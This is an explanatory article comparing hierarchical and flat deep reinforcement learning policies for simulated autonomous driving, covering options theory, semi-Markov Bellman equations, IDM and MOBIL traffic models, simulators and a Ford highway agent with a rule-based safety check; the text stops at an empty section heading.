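# Hierarchical deep reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, compared with flat policies

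## Driving as a sequence of decisions on several time scales

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts its behaviour towards actions that brought higher rewards. Deep reinforcement learning stores what the agent has learned in a neural network. Researchers have been applying it to autonomous driving for about a decade, nearly always in simulation, because the agent's mistakes during training would be dangerous on public roads.

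An agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions. A flat policy chooses one short-lived action after another, typically a steering angle and an acceleration every tenth of a second. A hierarchical policy adds a separate level, the high-level policy, for longer-lasting decisions such as a lane change, a stop or a point to reach. A low-level controller, which may be a second neural network or a hand-written formula, then carries out each decision by steering and accelerating the ego vehicle (the vehicle under the agent's control) for several seconds. Comparing the two kinds of agent fairly is harder than it looks, partly because they have more components in common than their names suggest.

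### The layers of the driving task

Psychologists and engineers divided driving into levels long before anyone trained a neural network to drive. Donges (1982) separated navigation, guidance and stabilization. Michon had a similar scheme of strategic, tactical and operational layers, which *Towards a Functional System Architecture for Automated Vehicles* (2017) traces to an inaugural lecture of 1971. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard that defines levels 0 to 5 of driving automation, uses Michon's terms. Strategic effort means deciding whether, when and where to go. Tactical effort includes deciding whether to overtake, and operational effort covers split-second corrections to steering and speed. The standard excludes strategic effort from the "dynamic driving task", and most learned driving agents also leave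 it out.

*Learning Personalized Discretionary Lane-Change Initiation for Fully Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) assigns Michon's three levels time scales of minutes or hours, seconds, and hundreds of milliseconds, respectively. Software developers usually want one more layer. The *Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) lists at least four, including a motion planner between behaviour selection and vehicle control that draws a path the vehicle can physically follow.

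A single overtaking manoeuvre involves decisions on all four time scales. A car at 120 km/h comes up behind a truck at 80 km/h on a motorway with two lanes in each direction.

| Layer | Typical duration | In the overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Route | minutes to hours | stay on this motorway until the exit |
| Manoeuvre | seconds | pull out, pass, pull back in |
| Trajectory | a few seconds ahead, with frequent revision | the curve across the lane line and the speed along it |
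| Control | tenths of a second or less | steering angle, throttle, brake |

*In-depth Analysis of Durations of Discretionary Lane Changes on Freeway* (Li, Yang and Pan, 2021) reports the durations of 2,905 lane changes by passenger cars, measured in drone recordings of a German motorway from the start of sideways movement to its end. Lane changes took an average of 7.6 seconds to the left and 7.8 to the right, and individual changes took between 3.6 and 21.6 seconds. American data in *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior* (2018) give a mean of 4.3 seconds on highways and 2.0 on local roads. Different roads may explain part of that gap, and different rules for when a lane change begins probably explain some of the rest.

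With the German figures, a car that starts to pull out 100 metres behind the truck takes about 22 seconds to overtake it. The car closes at 11 metres per second, so it gains about 84 metres during the lane change. It then needs about 7 seconds to pass the truck and get 40 metres clear, and nearly 8 more to move back. This takes three decisions at the manoeuvre level (pull out, pass and move back), but about 220 for a controller that issues ten commands a second.

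### The decision process and its formulas

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition rule $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $R$. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything useful for predicting the next one, so the agent doesn't need to remember earlier states.

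In *Autonomous Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nageshrao, Tseng and Filev (2019) reduced a highway agent's state to 27 numbers. Twenty-four are distances and relative speeds for up to six surrounding vehicles; the others are the ego vehicle's forward speed, lateral position and lateral speed. The designer chooses the reward, which might combine a small positive value for each step spent near 120 km/h with a large penalty for a crash. If these values are wrong, the agent will learn the wrong behavior.

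A policy $\pi$ gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The return is the sum of future rewards, with each later reward shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k}\, r_{t+k+1}$$

Learning means searching for the policy with the highest expected discounted return,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k}\, r_{k+1}\right],$$

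where the expectation $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ averages over the randomness of the traffic and of the policy itself. Two further quantities do most of the work inside the algorithms. The value function $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onwards under policy $\pi$. The action-value function $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. For the best possible policy the action values satisfy the Bellman equation,

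$$Q^{*}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^{*}(s',a')\right],$$

which states that an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best action available next. An agent that knows $Q^{*}$ needs no further planning. It takes the action with the largest value.

The effect of a discount factor depends on the length of a time step. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and ten steps a second, a reward that arrives when the overtaking ends, 22 seconds or 220 steps later, is discounted to about 11 per cent of its value. An agent that decides once a second with the same $\gamma$ discounts it to 80 per cent. Raising $\gamma$ to about 0.999 corrects this for the faster agent, but it leaves the harder problem of working out which of the 220 small commands contributed to the reward. This problem is one of the main motives for temporal abstraction, which lets a single decision stay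 in force for many time steps. Options and semi-Markov decision processes formalize this idea.

Real traffic also violates the Markov assumption, because the 27 numbers don't include whether the truck driver is about to pull out. The 2020 survey therefore treats driving as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent sees only part of the true state. A common, simple remedy is to give the network the last few observations instead of only the latest, which at least lets it detect a drift towards the lane line.

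### The learning methods that recur

*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers around 100 papers that use the driving simulator CARLA. More than 80 per cent of the work was model-free, meaning that the agent learns from experience without building a model to predict the traffic. Most of the work discussed below uses one of a few model-free algorithms.

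A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the value of each action on a short list, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Training moves each estimate towards the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, using random samples of stored experience and a slowly changing copy of the network for stability. Because DQN has to compare all the actions, it suits choosing from a list of manoeuvres but not setting a continuous steering angle. A popular variant, double DQN, reduces the tendency to overestimate action values.

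Actor-critic methods train two networks. The actor outputs an action and the critic estimates its value. Training then shifts the actor towards actions with higher estimated values. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) applies this to continuous commands such as steering and throttle, but it is unstable and its critic tends to overestimate the value of actions. Twin delayed DDPG (TD3) trains two critics, uses the lower of their estimates, and updates the actor less often.

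Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) also has an actor and a critic, but it learns only from experience that the current policy has just gathered. After each batch, it compares the new probability of each action taken with the old one, and removes the incentive to change that probability by more than a set limit, typically 10 or 20 per cent. PPO can either choose from a list of actions or output continuous commands, so it can be used at either level of a hierarchical agent.

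### Flat and hierarchical as a matter of degree

Hardly any agent covers all four layers in the table with a single flat policy. The route nearly always comes from outside the policy, as a line of points to follow or an instruction to take the next exit. A policy that outputs an acceleration, such as 1 m/s², still needs a controller to convert it into throttle or brake. So-called flat policies usually replace only the middle layers.

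In highway-env, a small open-source simulator that many of the studies use, the standard agent picks one of five actions once a second: change lanes to the left, change lanes to the right, speed up, slow down, or carry on. Built-in controllers then steer towards the chosen lane and hold the chosen speed, with 15 simulation steps per second. A DQN trained on these actions has one network and one level of learning, so a study may well list it as the flat baseline, but it is in effect a high-level policy on top of a hand-written low-level controller.

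The agent of Nageshrao and colleagues is a similar borderline case. Their double DQN chooses among twelve combinations of four speed choices and three lane choices, and conventional feedback controllers carry out the choice. They note that the design overlaps considerably with hierarchical reinforcement learning. Yet the agent is not committed to its choices for long, because a safety check monitors the gaps during a lane change and can abort it halfway. Conversely, a policy may output a three-second trajectory, drive only the first tenth of a second, and then replan, so it has a long horizon but no commitment to its plan.

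Whether an agent is called flat or hierarchical therefore matters less than how long each choice stays in force and how much the lower-level controller can already do without learning. If a "flat" agent must learn lane-keeping from scratch while the hierarchical agent has a built-in lane-keeping controller, the difference in their results reflects that controller as well as the hierarchy. Below, "hierarchical" refers only to agents whose upper-level choice directs a lower level over several time steps.

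### Simulated traffic: IDM and MOBIL

An agent learning to overtake needs other vehicles on the road, and in most highway experiments two hand-written formulas control them. The same formulas often serve as the baseline for evaluating the learned agent.

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) handles speed. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used it to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways. It sets a car's acceleration as

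$$\dot v = a - a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta} - a\,(s^{*}/s)^{2}, \qquad s^{*} = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}.$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ the driver's desired speed, $s$ the gap to the vehicle ahead and $\Delta v$ the closing speed. The first two terms make the car accelerate until it reaches $v_0$. The last makes it brake as the gap falls towards the desired gap $s^{*}$, which consists of a standstill distance $s_0$, a time gap $T$ and a term that grows with the closing speed. The maximum acceleration is $a$, the comfortable braking rate is $b$, and $\delta$ is an exponent. *On the number of freeway lanes and its positive or negative effect* (2024) lists typical values of $v_0 = 120$ km/h, $T = 1.5$ s, $a = 1.4$ m/s², $b = 2.0$ m/s² and $\delta = 4$.

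In the overtaking manoeuvre, those values and a standstill distance of 2 metres make the desired gap about 163 metres. An IDM car at full speed brakes at 0.9 m/s² when it is 200 metres behind the truck, and would brake at 3.7 m/s² if it were still at full speed at 100 metres. When a car approaches a stationary obstacle, IDM brakes less than the situation requires while the required braking is below the comfortable rate $b$, and more than it requires once it is above $b$, so the braking rate moves towards $b$ in both cases. Treiber and colleagues say this is why the model is free of collisions.

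MOBIL ("minimizing overall braking induced by lane changes") handles the lane. It uses the accelerations that IDM, or another car-following model, would produce before and after the change. A driver may move over only if the new follower would not have to brake harder than a safe limit $b_{\text{safe}}$, and does so only if

$$\tilde a_c - a_c + p\left[(\tilde a_n - a_n) + (\tilde a_o - a_o)\right] > \Delta a_{\text{th}}.$$

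The letters $c$, $n$ and $o$ stand for the driver's own car, the follower in the new lane and the follower in the old lane; a tilde marks acceleration after the change. The politeness factor $p$ weighs the neighbours' gains and losses against the driver's own. *Modeling lane-changing decisions with MOBIL* explains that it prevents changes that give the driver a trivial advantage at another's expense. The 2024 freeway study sets $p$ to zero, the safe limit to 4 m/s² and the threshold $\Delta a_{\text{th}}$ to 0.2. With these settings and an empty left lane, a driver approaching the 80 km/h truck at 120 km/h pulls out about 430 metres behind it, far earlier than in the running example.

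Pairing IDM with MOBIL is standard practice. *Improving Automated Driving through POMDP Planning with Human Internal States* (2020), for instance, uses IDM to control every simulated human's speed and MOBIL to control lane changes. In *Agents for Traffic Simulation* (2008), the models' inventors Kesting, Treiber and Helbing observe that such models assume rational drivers programmed to avoid collisions, and that the collisions that do occur in simulation have no explanatory or predictive power. An IDM car behind the ego vehicle will brake promptly for a clumsy cut-in every time. A collision rate from this kind of traffic therefore gives some information about the ego agent's mistakes but very little about how it would cope with other drivers' mistakes.

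### Test beds, and testing with the loop open or closed

Highway-env draws vehicles as rectangles on a flat road and moves them with simple equations. It runs fast on an ordinary computer, and its surrounding cars follow IDM and MOBIL. CARLA needs far more computing time. It uses the Unreal game engine to render towns and highways in three dimensions with weather and daylight, models suspension and tyre friction, and gives the agent data from simulated cameras, radar and lidar. An agent in highway-env can receive exact positions and speeds, whereas one in CARLA may have to work them out from images, so success in one simulator is not enough evidence of success in the other.

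The German lane-change times above come from highD, a dataset of drone recordings. In *The highD Dataset*, Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018) hovered a drone beside motorways at six sites around Cologne and extracted the paths of 110,000 vehicles from 16.5 hours of video at 25 frames a second. The vehicles covered 45,000 kilometres and made 5,600 complete lane changes, roughly one every eight kilometres, so lane changes are rare even in a large dataset. Each recording covers about 420 metres of road, and the median vehicle stays in view for 13.6 seconds, which is too short to capture the 22-second overtaking. The drone flew only by day, in sunny and windless weather.

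Open-loop testing is an easy way to evaluate an agent on recorded driving. The agent proposes an action for a recorded situation, and the evaluator measures how far the proposal is from what the human driver did. The proposal does not affect the recording, so if the agent steers slightly too far left, the next moment starts again from the human's position and the error disappears. In closed-loop testing, each decision starts from where the agent's previous actions have put the car, so small errors can add up until the car leaves its lane. An agent can therefore imitate human drivers closely in open-loop tests and still drive badly. For hierarchical agents, open-loop tests also cannot show whether the lower level could have completed the manoeuvre that the upper level chose.

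Closed-loop tests differ in whether the other vehicles react to the agent. In some tests, those vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the agent does, so if the ego vehicle brakes where the human driver did not, the car behind may hit it. In others, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) controls the vehicles, so they react, but only as IDM does. Large planning benchmarks such as nuPlan score the same planner in more than one of these ways.

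## How a decision that lasts several seconds is learned

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) gave the standard formal description of a decision that lasts, which they called an option, in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. They designed options to resemble ordinary actions as closely as possible. An agent can therefore choose "change lane to the left" and estimate its value much as it would for a single steering command. Driving researchers also use the terms "skill" and "manoeuvre", often with the same meaning.

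### The three parts of an option

An option $o$ has an initiation set $I_o$, the states in which the agent may start it. Its internal policy $\pi_o$ picks the action at every time step while the option runs. Its termination condition $\beta_o$ gives, for each state, the probability that the option ends there.

For a lane change to the left, the initiation set might contain every state with a lane on the left and a safe gap in it. The internal policy steers towards the centre of that lane. The termination condition is 1 if the car is centred there or the gap closes first, and 0 otherwise. The high-level policy picks an option that the current state allows, and picks again when that option ends. Because the internal policy receives the current state at every step, it can correct for a gust of wind or a bend, which a stored sequence of 50 steering angles could not.

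A one-step action fits the same definition. "Brake at 2 m/s² for a tenth of a second" is an option that can start wherever braking is possible, always selects that braking command, and has a termination probability of 1 in every state. A flat policy is therefore a high-level policy whose list contains only one-step options. A designer can also put one-step and longer options on the same list.

An option whose termination condition depends only on the current state can't be set to give up a lane change after eight seconds, because the state doesn't record when the lane change began. Sutton and colleagues call an option Markov if it needs only the current state, and semi-Markov if it also uses what has happened since it started. Their framework allows both, but the learning methods that update at every step need Markov options. A designer can often avoid this limit by adding the elapsed time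 to the state.

### The Bellman equation for actions of different lengths

Suppose the agent starts option $o$ in state $s$ at time $t$, and the option ends $d$ steps later in state $s'$. The return splits at that moment:

$$G_t = \underbrace{r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{d-1} r_{t+d}}_{R} + \gamma^{d}\, G_{t+d}.$$

The first part, $R$, is the discounted reward that the agent collects while the option runs. The second part is everything that follows, discounted by $d$ steps. Once the option has ended, the agent can do no better than choose the best option available in $s'$. Taking the expectation of both parts gives

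$$Q^{*}(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\left[R + \gamma^{d} \max_{o'} Q^{*}(s',o')\right].$$

This is the Bellman equation of a semi-Markov decision process, in which actions may last different lengths of time. If every option lasts one step, $d$ equals 1 and the equation reduces to the ordinary Bellman equation. Sutton and colleagues prove that any Markov decision process with a fixed set of options is a semi-Markov decision process, so the existing theory of such processes applies. The duration $d$ is inside the expectation because it is uncertain and related to the outcome. For example, a slow lane change tends to end in different traffic from a quick one.

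The exponent on $\gamma$ is easy to get wrong in an implementation. With ten steps a second and $\gamma = 0.99$, a program might multiply by 0.99 once per decision instead of once per time step. The agent would then value a clear road ten seconds away nearly as much as one a tenth of a second away, and would favour long options that end well.

The maximum in the equation covers only the options on the list, so $Q^{*}$ is the best value the agent can reach with that list. In one of Sutton and colleagues' examples, an agent moves around a grid of four rooms using options that each lead to a doorway. If the goal is in the middle of a room, the doorway options alone don't lead there, so the agent also needs single moves. A driving agent whose list lacks "stop on the hard shoulder" has the same problem when a tyre bursts.

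### A worked example: follow or pull out

Say the ego vehicle has caught up with the truck and is stuck behind it at 80 km/h. The agent loses 0.02 at every step spent below its desired speed. It can follow for 100 steps (10 seconds), after which the truck takes an exit. Or it can change lane, which takes 50 steps at the same cost per step, plus a single charge of 0.2 at the first step for disturbing the traffic on the left. Either way the road is then clear, and to keep the sums short the value of a clear road is zero. The two options are worth

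$$Q(\text{follow}) = -0.02 \cdot \frac{1-0.99^{100}}{1-0.99} \approx -1.27,$$

$$Q(\text{change lane}) = -0.2 - 0.02 \cdot \frac{1-0.99^{50}}{1-0.99} \approx -0.99.$$

Pulling out is better by 0.28. An agent that learns with the semi-Markov equation can discover this by trying each option once. When the lane change ends, the program adds up the 50 discounted rewards, adds $0.99^{50}$ times the value of the clear road, and assigns the total to the state where the decision was made.

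A one-step learner finds the value of the lane change far more slowly. It updates the value of each state from the value of the next one, so information about later outcomes moves back one step per update. Even in the ideal order, from the last step to the first, it needs 50 updates to get the value right. If it updates in driving order, it needs 50 complete lane changes. The table shows its estimates for the starting state, assuming that all estimates start at zero, that each update replaces the old estimate entirely, and that the agent always finishes the course of action it has begun.

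| Times each course has been driven | One-step estimate, follow | One-step estimate, change lane |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.02 | −0.22 |
| 25 | −0.44 | −0.64 |
| 50 | −0.79 | −0.99 |
| 68 | −0.99 | −0.99 |
| 100 | −1.27 | −0.99 |

For the first 67 rounds, the one-step learner ranks the two courses in the wrong order, because the penalty of 0.2 counts immediately while the effect of the longer delay behind the truck has not yet fully propagated back to the decision. In practice, both kinds of agent use smaller updates and need many more of them, but the long chain of steps still puts one-step learning at a disadvantage. The same effect occurs in planning. In the four rooms, with the goal in a doorway, two rounds of updates with doorway options gave every cell an accurate value, whereas two rounds with single moves reached only the cells within two moves of the goal.

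This comparison favours the option because the option comes with a ready-made lane-change controller and the flat agent uses the weakest form of flat learning. Flat agents can instead use multistep returns, which add up the rewards of many steps before relying on an estimate of later rewards. De Vries, Moerland and Plaat (2022), in *On Credit Assignment in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, show that an option's update is itself a multistep update that skips over the steps in between. Skipping those steps still helps, because some standard multistep methods stop adding up rewards at the first action that the agent's current best policy would not have taken. If a flat agent explores by issuing a random command on 5 per cent of steps, only about 8 per cent of its 50-step lane changes contain no random command. The option's update always covers the whole lane change, because it evaluates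 the decision to change lanes and ignores the individual commands.

### One update per manoeuvre or one per step

The method in the worked example is option-to-option learning. After each completed option it makes one correction,

$$Q(s,o) \leftarrow Q(s,o) + \alpha\left[R + \gamma^{d}\max_{o'}Q(s',o') - Q(s,o)\right],$$

where the learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. It reaches far back in time but makes poor use of data. Five seconds of lane changing give one training example, where a flat agent would get 50. The agent also learns nothing about a manoeuvre until it ends, and nothing at all about manoeuvres that it doesn't try.

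Sutton, Precup and Singh (1998), in *Intra-Option Learning about Temporally Abstract Actions*, removed these limits for Markov options. If an option depends only on the current state, a car halfway through a lane change is in the same position as a car that has just started the option from there. Every step can then serve as a training example:

$$Q(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma\, U(s',o)\right],$$

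$$U(s',o) = \bigl(1-\beta_o(s')\bigr)\,Q(s',o) + \beta_o(s')\max_{o'}Q(s',o').$$

$U$ is the value of arriving in $s'$ with option $o$ still running. It equals the value of continuing $o$ if the option does not end there, and the value of the best new choice if it does.

The same step can also update every other option that would have issued the same command. On a straight road with a steady truck ahead, "follow" and "keep the present speed" produce identical commands, so the agent can learn about both while using either one. Sutton and colleagues tested this in the four rooms with an agent that moved at random and never used a doorway option. Intra-option learning still found the options' correct values, whereas option-to-option learning would have no data in this case. When the agent was free to use the options, intra-option learning also reached accurate values faster than option-to-option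 learning. The four rooms form a small grid, and each option lasts only a handful of moves. The proof of convergence assumes deterministic options and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often, which no driving agent does.

The every-step rule gives up the long jump, a drawback that barely shows in the grids. In the lane change above, it moves value back one step at a time and again needs about 50 passes. The 1998 paper briefly mentions a compromise, which is to learn from the jump from each intermediate step to the end as well. These jumps are valid experience because the option could have started at any of those steps, so one lane change yields 50 long-range examples.

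### When steering and speed decisions overlap

Drivers steer and change speed at the same time, so a hierarchical agent may run two options at once. If it starts a 50-step lane change and a 20-step acceleration together, the acceleration ends 30 steps before the lane change. Those last 30 steps depend on a speed option that the agent had not yet chosen when the lane change began. Option-to-option learning needs one duration and one end state for each decision, but these two options end at different times and in different states.

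*Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* (De Cooman and Suykens, 2025) uses intra-option learning to train a simulated highway agent that runs two options at once. A network estimates the value of the active pair and is updated at every step. The agent replaces only an option that has ended, and any other continues into the next step. De Cooman and Suykens consider such combinations impossible with option-to-option learning, which updates only when an option ends. That is a little strong, since a program could treat the pair as finished whenever either option ends and carry the unfinished one into the next decision. But in one of their designs the agent sets a new speed at every step during a lane change, so the pair would finish at every step and this method would also update at every step.

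That rule formally requires Markov options. A target relative to the starting speed would depend on history, so they define speed changes as moves to the next multiple of 2 m/s. They report that the rule also worked for non-Markov options in their experiments.

### Leaving an option early

An agent that must finish every option it starts will sometimes drive badly, for example by completing a lane change after a faster car has appeared behind it in the new lane. To avoid this, the agent can compare the learned value of continuing, $Q(s,o)$, with the value of choosing again at each step, and drop the option if choosing again is worth more. Sutton and colleagues prove that this never makes the policy worse, and that it makes it strictly better from any state in which such an interruption might occur. In a simulated navigation task with seven landmarks, an agent took 600 steps to reach the goal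 when it ran each option to its end, and 474 when it could interrupt them. The best possible route in single moves took 425.

The proof assumes exact values, but a neural network's estimates fluctuate. When two options have nearly equal values, the car could start and abandon the same lane change several times. Designers can guard against this by requiring the alternative to be better by some margin before the car switches.

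An agent that learned its values through options behaves like a flat policy if it reconsiders its choice at every step, because it no longer commits to an option. Hierarchy during training and hierarchy while driving are therefore separate design choices, and an experiment with a "hierarchical agent" may test either or both.

### Setting a target instead of naming a manoeuvre

In a goal-conditioned hierarchy, the high-level policy outputs a target state, such as "left lane, 120 metres further on, at 100 km/h", instead of choosing from a list of options that someone has to write. The lower-level policy receives the target as an extra input and is rewarded for reaching it, so one network can serve every target. Each target is in effect an option that ends when the car reaches it or hits a step limit.

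De Vries and colleagues analyse a version by Levy and colleagues (2018) in which the lower level receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the target state and 0 otherwise. The agent can have more than two levels. If each of the two lower levels in a three-level agent can take up to ten actions to reach each target, one decision at the top can last up to 100 steps, or ten seconds at ten steps a second. On a real road the car never reaches a target exactly, so a driving version needs a tolerance, or a reward that grows as the car gets closer.

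Training both levels together is difficult because the lower level steers badly at first. If the high-level policy chooses the left lane as the target and the car is still in the right lane 90 metres on, the high-level policy learns that the left lane is a poor target. Levy and colleagues relabel the experience in hindsight, storing the episode as if the high-level policy had chosen the state that the car actually reached. The stored example is then valid however badly the lower level steered. Relabelling also provides many training examples from one episode, because each state along the way can be treated as the target for the states shortly before it.

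The weak point is the lower level's separate reward. Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016) argue in *The Option-Critic Architecture* that it ignores how a change in the lower level affects the overall task. A lower level rewarded only for reaching the left lane may arrive there at 70 km/h in front of a car doing 130. Dietterich's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* describes the general problem. A policy is recursively optimal if each subtask is solved as well as possible given the subtasks below it, but it can still be worse overall than a policy in which one subtask is solved less well. The designer can fix this by rewarding good end states (left lane, matching speed) more than bad ones, but must know in advance which end states are good.

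### Feudal learning, MAXQ and option-critic

The idea of a high level that sets tasks and a low level that earns rewards for carrying them out goes back at least to the feudal reinforcement learning of Dayan and Hinton (1993), the ancestor of today's goal-conditioned agents. Dietterich criticised its learning algorithm for not converging to any well-defined optimal policy. In his own method, MAXQ, the programmer divides the task into subtasks, each with its own end condition and its own reward for ending well. The value of choosing subtask $a$ within task $i$ is then a sum,

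$$Q(i,s,a) = V(a,s) + C(i,s,a),$$

where $V$ is the reward expected during the subtask and $C$ the reward expected from finishing the rest of the task afterwards. For overtaking, $V$ would cover the lane change, and $C$ the passing and the return to the right lane. Dietterich's main example is a simulated taxi on a five-by-five grid with 500 states. While the taxi is fetching its passenger, the passenger's destination makes no difference, so that subtask can ignore it. Sharing and simplifying subtasks in this way made learning much faster than flat Q-learning.

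Options, which Sutton and colleagues developed in the same years, were looser. In the simplest form, the programmer supplied the internal policies and the agent learned only when to use them. Option-critic, by Bacon and colleagues, was designed to learn everything from the task's own reward, so that the designer chooses only the number of options. It adjusts the internal policies much as an actor-critic method adjusts its actor, and it makes an option more likely to stop where choosing again is worth more than continuing. In the four rooms, the learned options tended to end near the doorways, although nobody had marked those as useful. With eight options per game, the method outscored the original deep Q-network on three of four Atari games.

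Without a correction, however, option-critic shrinks its options towards single steps. If the agent always picks the best option when it chooses afresh, continuing the current one can at most equal that choice, so the training signal never favours continuing. The underlying reason, according to *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), is that one-step actions alone can always represent an optimal policy, and hierarchical agents typically give up some performance to learn from less data. Bacon and colleagues countered the shrinking with a small bonus of 0.01 for continuing. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) describes a later remedy, the deliberation cost, which sets how much better a new option must be before it replaces the current one. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) applies the same method outside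 driving, to neural networks that route each input to a few specialised parts. In driving, an algorithm rewarded only for speed and safety has no incentive to discover a five-second lane change, so the designer has to set the length of the manoeuvre, either through a penalty for switching or by writing the option by hand.

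## A learned choice of manoeuvre above a fixed controller

In the most common hierarchical design, reinforcement learning only chooses the manoeuvre. Ordinary control code carries it out, because engineers have long known how to make a car hold its lane, keep a gap and change lanes. The usual reason for this split, given by Nageshrao and colleagues, who developed their highway agent at Ford, is that an agent that learns to decide and steer at the same time may need a very large amount of training data. A hand-written controller also steers competently from the start, which avoids the trouble of training both levels together.

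### One decision, from observation to hand-back

The Ford agent decides once a second. Suppose it is driving at 120 km/h, a truck 100 metres ahead is doing 80 km/h, and the left lane is empty.

The cycle begins with the 27 numbers that describe the traffic and the ego vehicle. The most important here are the gap of 100 metres and the closing speed of 11 metres per second. The simulator supplies exact values.

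A neural network with two hidden layers of 100 units then scores the choices. It outputs twelve values, one for each pairing of a speed command (accelerate at 2 m/s², hold speed, brake at 2 m/s², brake hard at 4 m/s²) with a lane command (stay, left, right). The reward has three equally weighted terms, for speed, lane position and distance to the vehicle ahead. The speed term is

$$r_v = e^{-(v - v_{\text{des}})^2/10} - 1,$$

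which is 0 at the desired speed $v_{\text{des}}$ and approaches −1 away from it. With a desired speed of 30 m/s, it is −0.59 for a car that is 3 m/s too slow and almost −1 for a car stuck behind the truck. The discount factor is 0.9 per decision, so a reward ten seconds away counts for 35 per cent of its value.

The agent selects the pair with the highest value, which here might be "left" with "hold speed". Before the car moves, a safety check compares the distance $d$ to a nearby vehicle with the closing speed $\Delta v$:

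$$d - (3\ \text{s})\cdot\Delta v > 15\ \text{m}.$$

For a lane change, the check covers the vehicle ahead and the nearest vehicles ahead and behind in the new lane. The truck passes the check at any gap above 48 metres. If a lane change fails the check, it does not start. If a speed command fails, the program instead holds speed, brakes or brakes hard, depending on how soon a collision would happen.

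A feedback controller then steers the car without the network. The program sets the car's sideways error to one lane width, as if the car were already supposed to be in the left lane. The controller calculates the steering from that error, the car's heading, the road's curvature, the speed and a planned duration of five seconds.

One second later, control returns to the upper level with new observations. The lane change is a fifth complete, and the program can still abort it if any of the three gaps becomes too small. Otherwise the car reaches the left lane after five decisions. In other agents, control returns to the upper level only when the manoeuvre ends.

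Nageshrao and colleagues trained the agent on a simulated three-lane ring road with up to 30 other cars. The simulator treats every vehicle as a point controlled by an acceleration and a sideways speed, so the results test the choice of manoeuvre far more than the steering controller. The average reward levelled off after about 2,000 episodes of at most 200 decisions each, or at most 111 hours of simulated driving. Without the safety check, the same algorithm never learned a usable policy and always ended in a collision. When the check rejects a choice, the program stores that choice in the agent's memory as though it had caused a crash, so the agent can learn from the mistake without crashing.

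In light traffic, the trained agent drove faster on average than both IDM alone and IDM with rule-based lane changes. In dense traffic all three drove at about the same speed, because changing lanes there was neither safe nor useful. Nageshrao and colleagues then continued training the agent with the choices that the safety check had rejected. Over a further 30,000 episodes the check intervened less and less often, but never stopped. They suggest that the network's approximation errors and the rigidity of the safety rules may both be responsible for the remaining interventions.

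### What the upper level may output

The Ford agent outputs a lane command and an acceleration. In other designs, the upper level makes more or fewer of the driving decisions, and the controller handles the others.

| Upper-level output | Example | Left to the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Lane command | left | speed, path and timing |
| Manoeuvre template | change left and accelerate | path, timing and the exact speed |
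| Target point | left lane, 120 m further on, at 100 km/h | a path to that point |
| Lane option with continuous speed | change left, and go 0.7 m/s faster | sideways path and timing |

Moghadam and Elkaim (2019), in *A Hierarchical Architecture for Sequential Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the simplest output, a lane command. Their simulator, DeepCars, is a two-dimensional game played on a grid. The agent receives its own lane number and an occupancy grid, which marks which of 40 cells contain a car. It chooses "left", "stay" or "right", and earns +1 for every step without a collision and −1 for a collision. Several deep Q-networks each completed 100,000 test steps without a collision, and a single hidden layer of 16 units was enough. A learner that stored its values in a table instead avoided 99.14 per cent of the cars. It had trained for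 only 50,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the networks, and most of its table was still empty, so the shorter training may explain part of its disadvantage.

Moghadam and Elkaim conclude that a layered driver is more reliable than an end-to-end one, which maps camera images straight to steering and acceleration. Their experiment does not test this claim, because it includes no end-to-end agent. It has no steering controller either, since the game moves the car directly to the next lane. The 100,000 clean steps show that a small network can learn when to change lanes if it is given the other cars' exact positions and every lane change succeeds.

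A target point, unlike a lane command, lets the upper level control the timing of a manoeuvre. At 120 km/h, a target in the left lane 120 metres ahead calls for a lane change of 3.6 seconds, and one 250 metres ahead calls for 7.5 seconds. However, the agent has to explore a continuous range of targets, many of which the car cannot reach, and the lower level needs a planner that can draw a path to any reasonable point. De Cooman and Suykens mention two earlier projects that take a similar approach, with the agent learning to set the parameters of a trajectory planner.

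The fixed controller can be complex. *A trajectory planning and tracking method based on deep hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, June 2025) places a learned decision model above a controller that fits a smooth curve, called a Bézier curve, and follows it with model predictive control. Model predictive control repeatedly predicts the car's next few moments and computes the commands that should keep it closest to the curve. In simulated urban traffic in CARLA, the system had a collision rate of 1.5 per cent, the lowest among the reinforcement learning methods compared, and its average speed was 7.04 per cent higher.

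### Manoeuvre templates trained on chosen scenarios

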